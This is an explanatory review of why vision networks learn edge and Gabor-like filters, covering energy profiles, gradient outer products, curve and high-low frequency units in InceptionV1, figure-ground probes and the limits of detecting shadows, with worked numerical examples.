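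The program started with 192 random patterns and was given 16 by 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of nature in the American Northwest. For each patch, it found the best amount of each pattern, and after every 100 patches it adjusted the patterns slightly to reduce the error. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns were small, oriented stripes of various widths. They resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in the first stage of the visual cortex but were less elongated. On average, the patterns were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for the cells.

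Olshausen and Field also tested their program on artificial images as a control. It returned single pixels for images built from a few isolated pixels, gratings for images built from a few gratings, and Gabor patterns for images built from a few Gabor patterns. The method therefore has no built-in bias toward edges, and it finds them in photographs because photographs contain them.

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The “Independent Components” of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, found similar filters with a different method, independent component analysis. It seeks filters whose outputs are statistically independent, so that knowing one output reveals nothing about the others. This is stricter than requiring zero correlation, which rules out only straight-line relations between pairs. In an earlier version of the work, Bell and Sejnowski (1996) compared these filters with principal components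 and another set of whitening filters, and found that the independent-component filters had the sparsest outputs.

These results show that edge-like filters match a real regularity in photographs. It is less certain that they are also the most efficient way to encode an image. *Natural Image Coding in V1* compares independent components with principal components and with a random set of filters that removes correlations equally well. The random filters respond most strongly to a middle range of detail but otherwise have no regular structure. The independent components are localised and oriented but have no clear advantage in reducing redundancy.

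Loxley's results also show which properties of a Gabor filter depend on the photographs. He assumed the Gabor formula and let the program adjust its parameters. Learning mattered most for the filter's size, its elongation and the spacing of its stripes. Learning the orientation and phase seemed to bring no benefit, so spreading both uniformly may work as well.

### The energy profile of a classifier

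All these programs had an objective that someone wrote in order to find hidden structure in images. The objective of a classifier is only to reduce errors in its labels. To find out what its first layer does with the statistics of photographs, Chowers and Weiss measured how sensitive all the filters together are to each principal component. They call the result the energy profile:

e_i² = (1/K) Σ_k (w_k · u_i)².

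Here w_k is one of the K filters, u_i is a principal component of the training patches, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels with three colours has 27 weights, so there are 27 components and the profile is a list of 27 numbers.

Random starting filters are about equally sensitive to all components. After training, the filters are most sensitive to components of intermediate fineness and not very sensitive to the coarsest and finest. Chowers and Weiss compared the sensitivity profiles of different networks by correlating them. CelebA in the table is a collection of face photographs.

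| Training images | Two random starts | VGG11 and ResNet18 | True and random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| CelebA | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The similarity doesn't come from the starting weights, because VGG11's profiles before and after training on true labels had average correlations of −0.18 to −0.04.

The last column shows the most surprising result, that a network trained on random labels developed nearly the same first-layer profile as one trained on the true labels. Chowers and Weiss assigned the random labels so that a picture of a dog was as likely to be labelled "truck" as "dog". A network can reduce its error on such a set only by memorising the images.

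Chowers and Weiss tested whether the profile might arise because it helps in recognising objects. It could help because the coarsest patterns in a photograph depend heavily on the lighting and the finest are often noise, so those in between should be more useful. They froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the rest of the network. On CIFAR-10, deep VGG networks with a frozen first layer were almost as accurate as fully trained ones, on both training images and new ones. The gap was larger in shallower networks.

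### Where the profile comes from

To explain the profile, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network. It has one layer of filters and no ReLU, its output is the average of the filters' responses over all positions, and training minimises the squared error. They assumed that different patches of an image are uncorrelated with each other and that the labels are uncorrelated with each component. With a very large number of patches, the profile after t steps of gradient descent is then

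e_i = c |1 − (1 − h L_i²)^t| L_i / (h² L_i²),

plus a remainder that vanishes if the starting weights are small. L_i is the strength of component i in the training patches (the square root of its average squared size), h is the step size, and c is a constant. The factor h² is the same for every component, so it affects only the overall scale.

With h = 0.1 and c = 1, the formula gives these values for three components:

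| Strength of the component, L | After 1 step | After 100 steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (coarse) | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 (intermediate) | 3 | 198 | 333 |
| 0.1 (fine) | 1 | 95 | 1,000 |

After one step, the sensitivity to each component is proportional to its strength. In any finite set of photographs, even random labels align slightly with each component by chance, and gradient descent has a larger alignment to act on when the component is stronger. Sensitivity to the strong components stops growing early because their term (1 − hL²)^t soon shrinks to almost zero, while sensitivity to the weaker ones continues to grow. At 100 steps, sensitivity is highest for the intermediate component, which is the peak that Chowers and Weiss measured in real networks.

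In the limit, the sensitivity is proportional to 1/L. Multiplying each sensitivity by its component's strength then gives 100 in all three rows, so all components contribute equally to the output and the filters whiten the image. If training stops earlier, the filters whiten only the stronger components. The formula doesn't include the labels, which explains why true and random labels lead to the same profile.

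The profiles of real networks, which have ReLUs and many layers, agree closely with the formula. The correlation was 0.90 for networks trained on ImageNet, 0.94 for VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10, 0.95 for a network trained only to tell dogs from cats, and 0.91 for one trained to tell dogs from frogs. For random filters it was about 0.1. Chowers and Weiss chose the value of t that fitted best, which raises the correlations somewhat, but adjusting one number can't by itself make a formula fit 27 values.

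They also multiplied one component of every patch in the photographs by a constant, and the learned profile changed as the formula predicts. As another check, they measured the correlation between first-layer outputs at positions ten pixels apart. It stayed above 0.5 with random filters, as in the image, but fell to about 0.2 with learned filters. Perfect whitening would reduce it to zero.

### An account based on what changes the output

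Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, propose that a layer's filters pick out the changes in a patch that most affect the network's output. The gradient ∇f of the output f with respect to a patch lists how much f would rise if each pixel in the patch became slightly brighter. Their proposal is that

WᵀW ∝ Σ ∇f (∇f)ᵀ,

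where W is a table with one filter in each row and the sum covers all patches of all training images. The left side shows how strongly the filters use each pair of pixels together, and is proportional to the filters' covariance. The right side is the average gradient outer product, apart from a constant factor. An outer product multiplies every entry of a list by every other entry and by itself.

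Suppose the output rises when the right pixel of a two-pixel patch gets brighter and the left one gets darker by the same amount. The gradient is (−1, 1), and its outer product with itself has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A filter with weights (−1, 1) gives the same table on the left side of the relation. A network whose output depends on contrast between neighbours should therefore have contrast filters. The opposite filter, (1, −1), also gives this table, so the relation doesn't determine which direction of edge a filter responds to.

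Beaglehole and colleagues calculated both sides for networks trained on ImageNet. The correlation between them was above 0.9 in every convolutional layer of AlexNet and VGG13, and in most layers of the other networks. It was lower before training.

This is less of an explanation than it first appears, because the filters are on both sides of the relation. A patch can affect the output only through the filters, so the gradient is itself a weighted sum of them:

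∇f = Σ_k g_k w_k,

where g_k is the effect on the output of a small change in unit k. If the squares of the g_k were equal on average and the products of different g_k averaged to zero, the two sides would match for any filters whatever. A high correlation is partly a sign that the later layers use the units fairly evenly.

Beaglehole and colleagues also prove that the relation holds exactly after one step of gradient descent, under strict assumptions. All filters start at zero, and the step uses the whole training set and the squared error. The rest of the network must output zero when it receives zeros, and its slope there must be nonzero and the same for every patch. A network with tanh activations and constant later weights meets these conditions, but one with ReLU activations does not, because the ReLU has no single slope at zero.

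Under these assumptions, the first step makes every filter a multiple of one pattern, the sum of the training patches weighted by their labels. The gradients are then multiples of that pattern too, which is why the two sides agree. But AlexNet's first layer contains varied filters, not one repeated pattern. Chowers and Weiss's simplified network has a similar limitation. Each of its filters receives the same correction at every step, so any differences between them come only from their starting weights.

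The most persuasive evidence for the account comes from a method that starts without filters. A kernel method predicts an image's label from its similarity to each training image. Beaglehole and colleagues compared images patch by patch, using a table M that sets how much each combination of pixels counts. At first, all pixels counted equally. They fitted the predictions to the labels, replaced M with the average gradient outer product of those predictions, and repeated these steps.

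The main patterns in M resembled edge detectors after training on photographs of house numbers. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, they often resembled Gabor filters of different orientations. The table learned from house numbers also picked out edges in ImageNet photographs. Both similarity measures produced edge patterns, although only one comes from the theory of infinitely wide convolutional networks.

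However, the patches were only 3 or 7 pixels wide, and at that size any smooth pattern that is positive on one side and negative on the other looks like an edge filter. Olshausen and Field's warning about the strongest principal components also applies here. The patterns' effect on whole photographs is better evidence, because they visibly emphasise outlines.

### Why are single filters localised and oriented?

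Both accounts describe the filters only as a group. Rotating the group means replacing each filter with a mixture of all of them in a way that preserves lengths and right angles. A rotation changes neither the table WᵀW nor the energy profile, which can be calculated from that table.

The two whitened outputs from the start of this section, s and d, show how different such groups can look. Mixing them into (s + d)/√2 and (s − d)/√2 gives two new outputs, which in terms of the pixels are

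1.94a − 1.22b and −1.22a + 1.94b.

These also have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with each other. The original pair consists of a brightness filter and an edge filter, while the new pair consists of two spot filters, each comparing one pixel with a scaled-down value of its neighbour. *Temporal Adaptation Enhances Efficient Contrast Gain Control on Natural Images* states that whitened data stay white under any rotation, and describes a model that uses the free choice of rotation to remove redundancy beyond pairwise correlations.

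Sparseness is one way to choose among the rotations. For a uniform patch with a = b = 1, the pair with the edge filter gives s = 1.03 and d = 0, so only one output is active. The spot filters both respond, with 0.73 each. Under the penalty log(1 + x²), the total is 0.72 for the pair with the edge filter and 0.85 for the spot filters. Uniform patches are common in photographs, so training for sparseness will tend to favor the pair with the edge filter. Olshausen and Field whitened their photographs before training, so the sparseness term determined the choice of rotation.

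A classifier's objective normally has no sparseness term, but its network does have ReLUs. Without them, the next layer could undo any rotation, so it wouldn't matter which filters of a group the first layer had. The choice matters with ReLUs because they act on each output separately. For example, the patch (0, 1) is an edge and the patch (0.5, 0.5) is uniform. After the ReLU, the brightness and edge filters give 0.51 and 0 for both patches, so the next layer can't distinguish them. It can with the spot filters, which give 0 and 1.94 for the first patch and 0.36 and 0.36 for the second.

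The brightness and edge filters would need a third filter, the edge filter with its signs reversed, to separate the two patches. Real first layers contain such opposite pairs, and Shang and colleagues' experiments support the view that the ReLU causes them. The ReLU therefore probably also influences which rotation training settles on. It may also favour sparse responses, since it sets every negative sum to zero, but none of the experiments described here tests whether it makes filters localised and oriented. Comparing networks that differ only in whether the first layer has a ReLU would be useful.

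Chowers and Weiss found almost the same energy profile in every network they trained on CIFAR-10, but other researchers' CIFAR-10 networks have only sometimes learned Gabor filters. A stable profile for a group of filters evidently doesn't guarantee that the individual filters will have any particular shape.

### Do the later layers need edge filters?

The random-label result is strong evidence against one version of the idea that edge filters appear because later layers need edges to recognise objects. If memorising arbitrary labels gives the first layer the same profile, then the usefulness of edges for recognising dogs or trucks can't determine that profile.

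A weaker version of this explanation could still be true. Even a network that memorises its training set has to tell thousands of images apart, and less redundant inputs might make this easier for the later layers. Chowers and Weiss also compared only the energy profiles of networks trained on true and random labels. Two networks could have matching profiles even if the individual filters were clean Gabor filters in only one of them.

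The frozen-layer experiment has a similar limit. The first layer of VGG11 has 64 filters, and a patch consists of only 27 numbers. Before the ReLU, 64 random weighted sums are almost certainly enough to recover all 27. The second layer can then combine the random filters into whatever filters the network needs, including edge filters. Freezing the first layer does little harm to deep networks, which shows that edge detection doesn't have to happen in that layer, but the experiment doesn't show whether it has to happen at all.

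The labels can also affect the first layer's profile when they depend on a simple property of patches. Chowers and Weiss sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how strongly a chosen component was present and divided them into ten equal classes, so that the correct label depended directly on that component. For one such component, the correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels fell to around zero.

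Ordinary labels hardly depend on such properties. In CIFAR-10 and in a ten-class part of ImageNet, the correlation between each class and each component was close to zero. Photographs of dogs don't consistently contain more or less of any single component than other photographs do, so training on the label "dog" does little to move the first layer away from the profile that the photographs alone would produce.

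Beaglehole and colleagues attribute edge detectors to the nature of the task, since networks and kernel methods both learn them. This is evidence against explaining the detectors by the details of one architecture. It doesn't establish whether the task or the images are responsible, because all their tasks used images with edges in them. Their accuracy figures also fit poorly with the idea that edge patterns appear because they are needed.

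| Training images | Kernel method, all pixels equal | Kernel method with learned M |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Traffic signs | 91.8% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.6% | 37.6% |

Edge patterns appeared on CIFAR-10 although they raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The benefit is obvious in recognising handwritten digits placed in random noise, where the method with a learned M did far better than the one without it. These patterns can evidently form whether they help a lot or hardly at all.

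The two accounts are compatible. The outer-product relation doesn't require the labels to mean anything, because the output of a network that has memorised random labels also depends more on some changes in a patch than on others. Chowers and Weiss's account explains more about the first layer because it predicts the filters' overall sensitivity from the photographs, while the outer product has to be calculated from a trained predictor.

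### Eight filters that recur in later layers

Filters of this kind also appear far beyond the first layer. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) studied a ConvNeXt V2 network, a recent convolutional design that separates two operations that older networks combine. Each 7 by 7 filter first processes the output of a single unit, and 1 by 1 filters then mix the results from different units.

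Babaiee and colleagues had earlier grouped millions of such 7 by 7 filters from all layers of networks of this type and found that most patterns resembled a Gaussian (a round blob that fades smoothly) or its derivatives. They then replaced the filters in one ConvNeXt network with the closest matches from a set of candidates, allowing changes of scale and base level. They removed the least important candidates one at a time, and accuracy on ImageNet stayed roughly stable until only eight were left. They call these the master key filters.

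| Filters | What they compute |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Difference between neighbouring positions, shifted up, down, left or right of the centre |
| 5 and 6 | Wider, centred difference, one horizontal and one vertical |
| 7 | Sharpening |
| 8 | Slight blurring |

The horizontal derivative of a Gaussian g with width σ is −(x/σ²) g. It is positive on one side, negative on the other and fades in all directions, much like a Gabor filter with one dark and one light stripe. Its spread, measured as the spatial variance of the absolute weights, is twice as large in the direction of the change as across it. For the two centred difference filters, Lindeberg and colleagues measured ratios of 2.08 and 2.05. When they replaced all eight learned filters with idealised Gaussian versions, the network's accuracy on ImageNet was almost as high as before.

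The eight include no diagonal edge filter. The network doesn't need one, because a derivative in any direction θ is a weighted sum of the horizontal and vertical ones:

∂_θ = cos θ ∂_x + sin θ ∂_y.

For a diagonal at 45 degrees, both weights are 0.71, and the 1 by 1 filters can supply them. AlexNet instead has separate filters for many orientations in its first layer.

Scale-space theory also arrives at Gaussian derivatives, without using labels or the statistics of photographs. It starts from axioms about how the first stage of a visual system should treat changes such as shifting or resizing the image. The agreement with learned filters is suggestive, but the set of eight filters comes from a search in a single network, and the widths could vary in the fits.

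A filter that takes horizontal differences detects different things in different layers. Near the input, it responds to vertical edges in brightness or colour. In a later layer, it takes differences in an earlier unit's activations, so if that unit responds to fur, the filter's output marks where the fur begins or ends.

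## What do the middle layers build out of edges?

In InceptionV1, units in the first two layers respond mostly to short edges and colour contrasts. The third layer, conv2d2, is the first with units that respond to simple shapes. By the fifth layer, mixed3b, some units respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels and others to the borders of objects.

The researchers who catalogued the network sorted the 1,056 units in its first five layers into families. The units in a family respond to variations of one pattern, such as the same curve at different angles.

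| Layer | Shapes | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | Lines (about a quarter of the units), tiny curves and corners, one tiny circle | Colour contrasts, hatching, fine and coarse textures |
| mixed3a | Curves, small circles, triangles | Absence of colour, changes from fine to coarse detail |
| mixed3b | Cleaner curves, circles, spirals, S-shapes | Object boundaries, spots of one colour surrounded by another |

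The shapes get larger partly because the receptive fields do. Based on the network's filter sizes and steps, a unit's receptive field is 19 pixels wide in conv2d2, at most 59 in mixed3a, and at most 91 in mixed3b. A circle with a radius of 60 pixels is 120 pixels across, so even a mixed3b unit can respond only to an arc of it.

A line unit in conv2d2 responds more to one long line than to the repeated stripes of a Gabor filter. Its weights cover a 3 by 3 block of positions, so it can add up edge activations along the line. *Curve Detectors* suggests that line and curve units use weak negative weights for neighboring parallel lines to distinguish a single line from a striped texture. The distinctions are still rough at this stage, and a line unit also responds moderately to a small curve that touches the line.

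### How edge pieces make a curve

An arch, such as the top of a circle, has a rising piece on the left, a flat piece in the middle and a falling piece on the right. Suppose a unit gives a weight of 1 to each of these pieces in its place, −1 to a falling piece on the left or a rising piece on the right, and 0 to everything else.

| Pieces, from left to right | Sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Rising, flat, falling (an arch) | 3 | 3 |
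| Rising, none, falling (a pointed roof) | 2 | 2 |
| Flat, flat, flat (a level line) | 1 | 1 |
| Rising, rising, rising (a sloping line) | 0 | 0 |
| Falling, flat, rising (a bowl) | −1 | 0 |

The learned curve units in mixed3b work in much the same way, except that their inputs are mainly line units and less selective curve units from mixed3a. Olah and colleagues found that a mixed3b curve unit has positive weights along its arc for an earlier curve unit of the same orientation, and negative weights for one of the opposite orientation. If the earlier unit's orientation differs only slightly, its positive weights are often larger towards the end of the arc whose angle is closer to its own. Curve units of other orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated.

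The network builds its small circle units in mixed3a from early curves and the tiny circle unit in conv2d2, and its triangle units from lines in different positions. But the shape that strongly activates a unit may not be a good guide to how later layers use it. Researchers who catalogued the triangle units found that later units often seem to use them just as evidence of several edges, or combine them with many other units to detect outlines that bulge outwards.

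### Do the curve units respond as the weights predict?

Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that activated one of the ten curve units in mixed3b. As a photograph turned, that unit's response gradually fell while the response of the unit with the next orientation rose. When they tested drawn curves, each unit responded to a wide range of radii but was more selective for orientation.

The tighter the curve, the wider the range of orientations that activated a unit. This makes sense because a tight arc contains more directions than a gentle arc of the same length. An arc of length s and radius r turns through s/r radians, so 60 pixels of arc turn through 57 degrees at a radius of 60 pixels and 115 degrees at a radius of 30. A straight line has only one direction, and it activated the units weakly and within a narrow band of angles, much like the level line in the table above.

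Angles were a harder test, because a unit that merely responded to edges in suitable directions might respond to angles as strongly as to curves. A unit responded somewhat when one arm of the angle lined up with part of the arc it responds to most strongly, and more when both arms did. Cammarata and colleagues then rounded the corner in steps until the angle became an arc, and the strongest response rose with each step. The units therefore respond more strongly to curves than to the closest alternatives, though not only to curves.

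The units also respond slightly more when short lines cross the curve at right angles, an effect Cammarata and colleagues call combing. They suggest several causes without favouring one. The preference could help the network recognise wheels and clock faces, which have such lines along their rims, or it could help with fur. It could also be a by-product of a convenient way of wiring a curve detector. Combing appears in many networks, including some trained on photographs of places.

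Curve units become more selective from layer to layer and then more specialised. In conv2d2 and mixed3a, they also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. This response disappears in mixed3b, probably because of the negative weights for opposite curves. The ten units leave some gaps in the orientations they cover, which are partly filled by units that respond to two orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked at combinations of units and found more curve detectors that help fill the gaps. In the next layer, mixed4a, the photographs that activate unit 406 show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, though the unit at first looks like another curve unit with odd responses at two other angles.

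### The hand-built copy

The hand-built curve units in *Curve Circuits* approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, including many that are not curve units.

The match is good evidence that the group's account of the circuit is broadly correct, but weaker evidence that it is complete. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the role of the learned units' many smaller weights. Drawn curves contain little besides the curve, so two units could respond alike to them but differently to photographs, where the smaller weights have more input to act on.

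### A unit for the absence of colour

Most units in the earliest layers need some pattern to be present. The black-and-white units in mixed3a respond when colour is missing, and nearly all their large weights are negative weights on colour units in the layer before. In simplified form, the activation is

a = ReLU(b − w₁c₁ − w₂c₂ − …),

where the c's are the activations of the colour units, the w's are positive numbers and b is a positive constant. If b and all the w's are 1, a patch that activates no colour unit gives 1. A patch that activates one colour unit at 0.4 gives 0.6, and a patch with activations of 0.7 and 0.5 gives 0, because the sum is negative. The unit approximates the logical statement "not (red or green or blue or …)".

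Colour units also change at this layer. Many from mixed3a onwards compare a colour with the absence of colour instead of with its opposite.

Black-and-white units could help a classifier because greyscale photographs may be more common in some ImageNet classes than in others. The researchers who catalogued these units mention one that responds to black-and-white portraits. At a single position, though, a unit in mixed3a can't distinguish a black-and-white photograph from a grey patch in a colour photograph, such as the fur of a black dog.

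### Fine detail on one side, coarse detail on the other

Fifteen units in mixed3a respond to places where a finely detailed region meets a smoother one. The researchers, who had not expected to find these units, called them high-low frequency detectors because fine detail has a high spatial frequency, meaning that brightness changes many times over a short distance.

One of these units responds strongly to photographs of the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head and the mesh of a microphone, both sharp against a blurred background. It also responds to the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark, even though the text isn't at the edge of an object.

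*High-Low Frequency Detectors* traces all fifteen units to the same two groups of units in conv2d2, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. A simplified detector for fine detail on the left computes

x = (F_left − F_right) + (C_right − C_left),

where F and C are the activations of the fine and coarse groups on each side. If sharp fur is on the left and blurred grass is on the right, F_left and C_right are 1 and the others are 0, so x is 2. Fur on both sides gives 0, and swapping the sides gives −2, which the ReLU sets to zero. Each of the fifteen units arranges the two groups at a different angle.

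To check that the groups respond to fineness, the researchers showed the network wave patterns of different widths. One group responded to narrow waves and the other to wide ones, and rotating the pattern made little difference. They then drew images with narrow waves on one side and wide waves on the other. Each detector responded to these images only over a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen detectors covered all 360 degrees.

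These units fit neither half of the common summary. They respond to a pattern of light, the change from fine detail to coarse detail, which is not an edge, a shadow or a named part. Photographers call the look of an out-of-focus background bokeh, but there is no everyday word for the place where the detail changes. A survey that only matched units to existing words would miss these units or mislabel them. People could still understand them quite easily after looking at the weights and drawing suitable test images.

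### How boundary units combine these cues

The next layer, mixed3b, uses high-low frequency units mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Unit 345, for example, responds to vertical boundaries. It adds up evidence from edges, colour contrasts, line ends and high-low frequency units, with positive weights arranged along a vertical line. If one cue is weak, another can make up for it. A white dog on snow may have a faint outline, but its fur still differs in texture from the snow.

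Unit 345 gives similar positive weights to high-low frequency units that respond to fine detail on the left and to those that respond to it on the right, so its response hardly depends on which side has the finer detail. Complex Gabor units likewise respond to a brightness edge regardless of which side is brighter.

Other boundary units also use negative weights. Unit 314 responds to two boundaries at once, and high-low frequency units oriented at certain angles lower its activation. A change in detail at one of those angles would suggest a border where the object should continue. Of the 20 mixed3b units with the largest overall weights from high-low frequency units, eight help detect some kind of boundary.

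The name "object-boundary units" describes what these units are useful for more than what they compute. An embroidered patch on a cushion could have edges, a different colour from the cloth around it and a finer texture. A unit that adds these cues together would respond to the patch's edge as well as the cushion's.

### How reliable are the families?

The researchers who made the catalogue call its families ad hoc. They suspect that some reflect real groups of units, while others are there for convenience or have little evidence behind them. Checking the curve units took months, but many other units got only a few minutes. Distill, the online journal that published the research, asks readers to treat the whole series as early exploratory work.

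Many units in mixed3b have no simple description. Some seem to be a step toward detecting an animal's body part, but they respond to too many other things to be called part detectors and are too specific to be called edge or texture units. Others are easier to name, including fur units and crude head units. This mixture makes it hard to say at which layer the network stops detecting simple patterns and starts detecting parts.

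An automatic method gives the families some independent support. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, rotated and mirrored ImageNet photographs to make 32 versions of each and recorded the activations in mixed3b at matching points. A second network then learned a dictionary of items, each describing a pattern of activations across all 32 versions. The similarity between two items i and j was

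S_ij = max_g cos(f_i, g(f_j)),

where f_i and f_j are the two patterns, g is any of the 32 rotations and reflections, and cos is the cosine similarity. An arch and a bowl therefore count as the same curve in different orientations.

The items formed clusters that largely matched the families people had drawn up by hand. As geometry predicts, the line item matched itself after half a turn, while the curve items needed a full turn. However, corners and small dents shared one cluster that ran gradually from angular to rounded shapes, so some boundaries between families are a matter of choice. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, which doesn't compare rotated versions, separated the families less clearly. How distinct the families appear therefore depends partly on treating rotated copies as the same pattern.

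### Do other networks learn the same families?

The catalogue covers one old network and would be less useful if its families of units were found only in that network. In 2020, Olah and colleagues reported curve and high-low frequency units in AlexNet, VGG19 and a 50-layer ResNet, but called this evidence anecdotal.

Researchers later found high-low frequency units between 29% and 33% of the way through AlexNet, InceptionV1, InceptionV4 and the same ResNet. In three networks besides InceptionV1, the units' weights again split into a fine group and a coarse group. A version of AlexNet trained to classify places had possible examples for three directions. The similar weights are better evidence that the networks share a feature than the similar pictures are, because two units can respond to the same photographs for different reasons. But the researchers presented examples they had found, which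 doesn't establish how many units in each network have a counterpart elsewhere.

Other researchers have used probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property of the image from a layer's activations. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), probes for the high-low frequency pattern were most accurate in intermediate layers and much less accurate in the earliest and latest ones. Probes for snakes became steadily more accurate with depth. These results fit the idea that the frequency pattern is an intermediate step, although a probe can succeed even if no single unit responds to the pattern.

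Transformers also learn curve detectors, so this family of detectors evidently does not require convolution. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a set of them in the second layer of a vision transformer. Each responds to curves at one angle, and together they cover all angles.

Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that artificial networks might reveal features that biologists could look for in brains. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors were a candidate. Ding, Tran and colleagues described something similar in mice in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026). They recorded neurons in mice viewing 5,100 photographs, and trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. They used this network to make 20 very different images for each neuron, all of which should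 activate that neuron strongly.

For many neurons, the images divided the receptive field into two parts. One part could contain any piece of a preferred texture, usually a fine one, while the other had to contain a fixed, coarser pattern. In photographs that strongly activated these neurons, the division tended to follow an object's border. Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, says in a University of Göttingen announcement that such differences in texture are the kind of signal needed to separate an object from its background.

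Because a convolutional network generated the images, they might have reflected its responses rather than the animals', so Ding and colleagues showed them to the same mice. On average, the neurons' responses reached 75% of their response to the single best image, against a predicted 85%. The mouse neurons only partly resemble InceptionV1's units. The coarse side of a mouse neuron's receptive field needs a particular pattern in a particular place, while InceptionV1's units respond to coarse detail more generally.

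### Which side of a border is the object?

A boundary unit that ignores the direction of change can't indicate which side of the boundary belongs to the object. Psychologists call the object the figure and its surroundings the ground. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines whether 25 vision transformers separate figure from ground and which cues they use.

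The researchers trained probes on photographs with one main object. A transformer divides an image into square patches and computes a list of activations f for each. The probe turns this list into a probability that the patch belongs to the object,

p = σ(w · f + b),

where w and b are learned and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The best probe was right for 98.2% of patches in new photographs. Probes did much worse on networks with random weights, so the networks must have learned most of this information.

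The researchers then filled the object and background with random textures or colours and applied the same probes without retraining them. A probe that relied on fur or grass would fail on these images. Accuracy didn't fall for several networks, but it fell substantially for most of those trained to recognise objects from ImageNet labels, as InceptionV1 was. Even these beat a guess based on position alone.

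In tests of different cues using drawn shapes, many probes almost always chose a random shape surrounded by background as the figure. Most also favoured the side of a curved border that bulges outwards, but less strongly. For stripes with parallel sides, simple rules based on area and position sometimes did as well as the probes, so that result is ambiguous. The probes showed no clear preference for symmetrical regions.

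The networks separated figure from ground best around their middle layers. Probes on early layers were fairly accurate on ordinary photographs but little better than chance on the altered ones, which suggests that these probes relied on properties that tend to accompany objects. Sharpness is one such property, because photographers usually focus on their subject. InceptionV1's high-low frequency units detect which side of a boundary is sharper, but a rule that always treated the sharper side as the object would fail on a smooth cup in front of a patterned curtain.

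Similar tests on convolutional networks would be needed to show whether their middle layers also use surroundedness and outward curves to separate figure from ground. InceptionV1 plausibly uses outward curves, since its triangle units help detect outlines that bulge outwards. Even for the transformers, a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it to recognise the object.

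## Do classifiers represent shadows and lighting?

The edge of a shadow can be as sharp as the edge of an object. People who say that a network detects light and shadow may mean that it can tell these two kinds of edge apart, that it responds to changes in brightness, or that it uses shading, the gradual change of brightness over a curved surface, to estimate an object's three-dimensional shape.

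Units in a classifier's first layers respond to changes in brightness, but this doesn't imply that the network can recognise a cast shadow, the dark area where one object blocks light from another.

### Shadow or dark paint?

The light that a matte surface sends to the camera is

L = R × E,

where E is the illumination, or the amount of light falling on the surface, and R is the reflectance, the fraction of that light the surface reflects. Very different surfaces can therefore look the same.

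| Surface | Reflectance | Illumination | Light reaching the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale wall in full light | 0.8 | 100 | 80 |
| The same wall in shadow | 0.8 | 50 | 40 |
| Darker paint in full light | 0.4 | 100 | 40 |

Suppose an edge filter with three rows of (−1, 0, 1) lies across the border of the shadow, with the values 40, 40 and 80 under each row. Each row gives 80 − 40 = 40, so the filter gives 120 in total, and it gives the same total across the border of the darker paint. Cameras don't record light in exact proportion, but equal amounts of light of the same colour still produce equal pixel values, so the two totals would still match.

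Changing the filter's weights wouldn't help, because its inputs are the same in both cases. Adding layers wouldn't help either, as long as a unit's receptive field contains only the border and the even areas beside it. The network needs information from elsewhere in the image to distinguish the two cases.

One cue that a dark region is a shadow is a texture that continues across its border. Suppose a wall has pale bricks with a reflectance of 0.8 and mortar with a reflectance of 0.4. They reflect 80 and 40 units under 100 units of light, and 40 and 20 in a shadow that halves the light. The bricks are twice as bright as the mortar on both sides of the border, whereas a coat of opaque paint would hide the pattern. But a filter that takes the difference between brick and mortar gives 40 in the light and 20 in the shadow, so a later unit would have to allow for the change of scale to recognise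 that the pattern continues. A stain that halved both reflectances would produce exactly the same values as the shadow.

A blurred border is another cue. The sun appears about half a degree wide, so points along the edge of a shadow receive light from only part of it. On a surface facing the sun, the blur is about 9 millimetres wide for every metre between the surface and the object shading it. Paint usually has a sharper border, but it also looks blurred when out of focus, and a shadow is sharp where the object touches the surface, as at a dog's paws.

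The position of the object casting the shadow and the direction of other shadows in the scene also help. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier work that reliably detecting and removing shadows takes context from the whole image and links between objects and their shadows, rather than local appearance alone.

Some units in a classifier's middle layers could help it separate shadows from objects, even if none responds specifically to shadows. InceptionV1's boundary units, for example, combine brightness edges with changes in texture, so they might respond less to a shadow crossing a carpet than to the edge of the carpet.

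### What do brightness-gradient units do?

"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" lists brightness-gradient units in both mixed3a and mixed3b. Of the units it lists, these seem closest to shading detectors, since they respond to brightness that changes across a region.

A small edge filter detects gradual changes poorly. If brightness rises by 1 per pixel, the 3 by 3 filter above gives 6, compared with 120 for a sudden step of 40. Over 40 pixels, the gradual rise also totals 40. A unit in mixed3a can combine evidence over a region that wide, which makes the slope easier to distinguish from small random variations.

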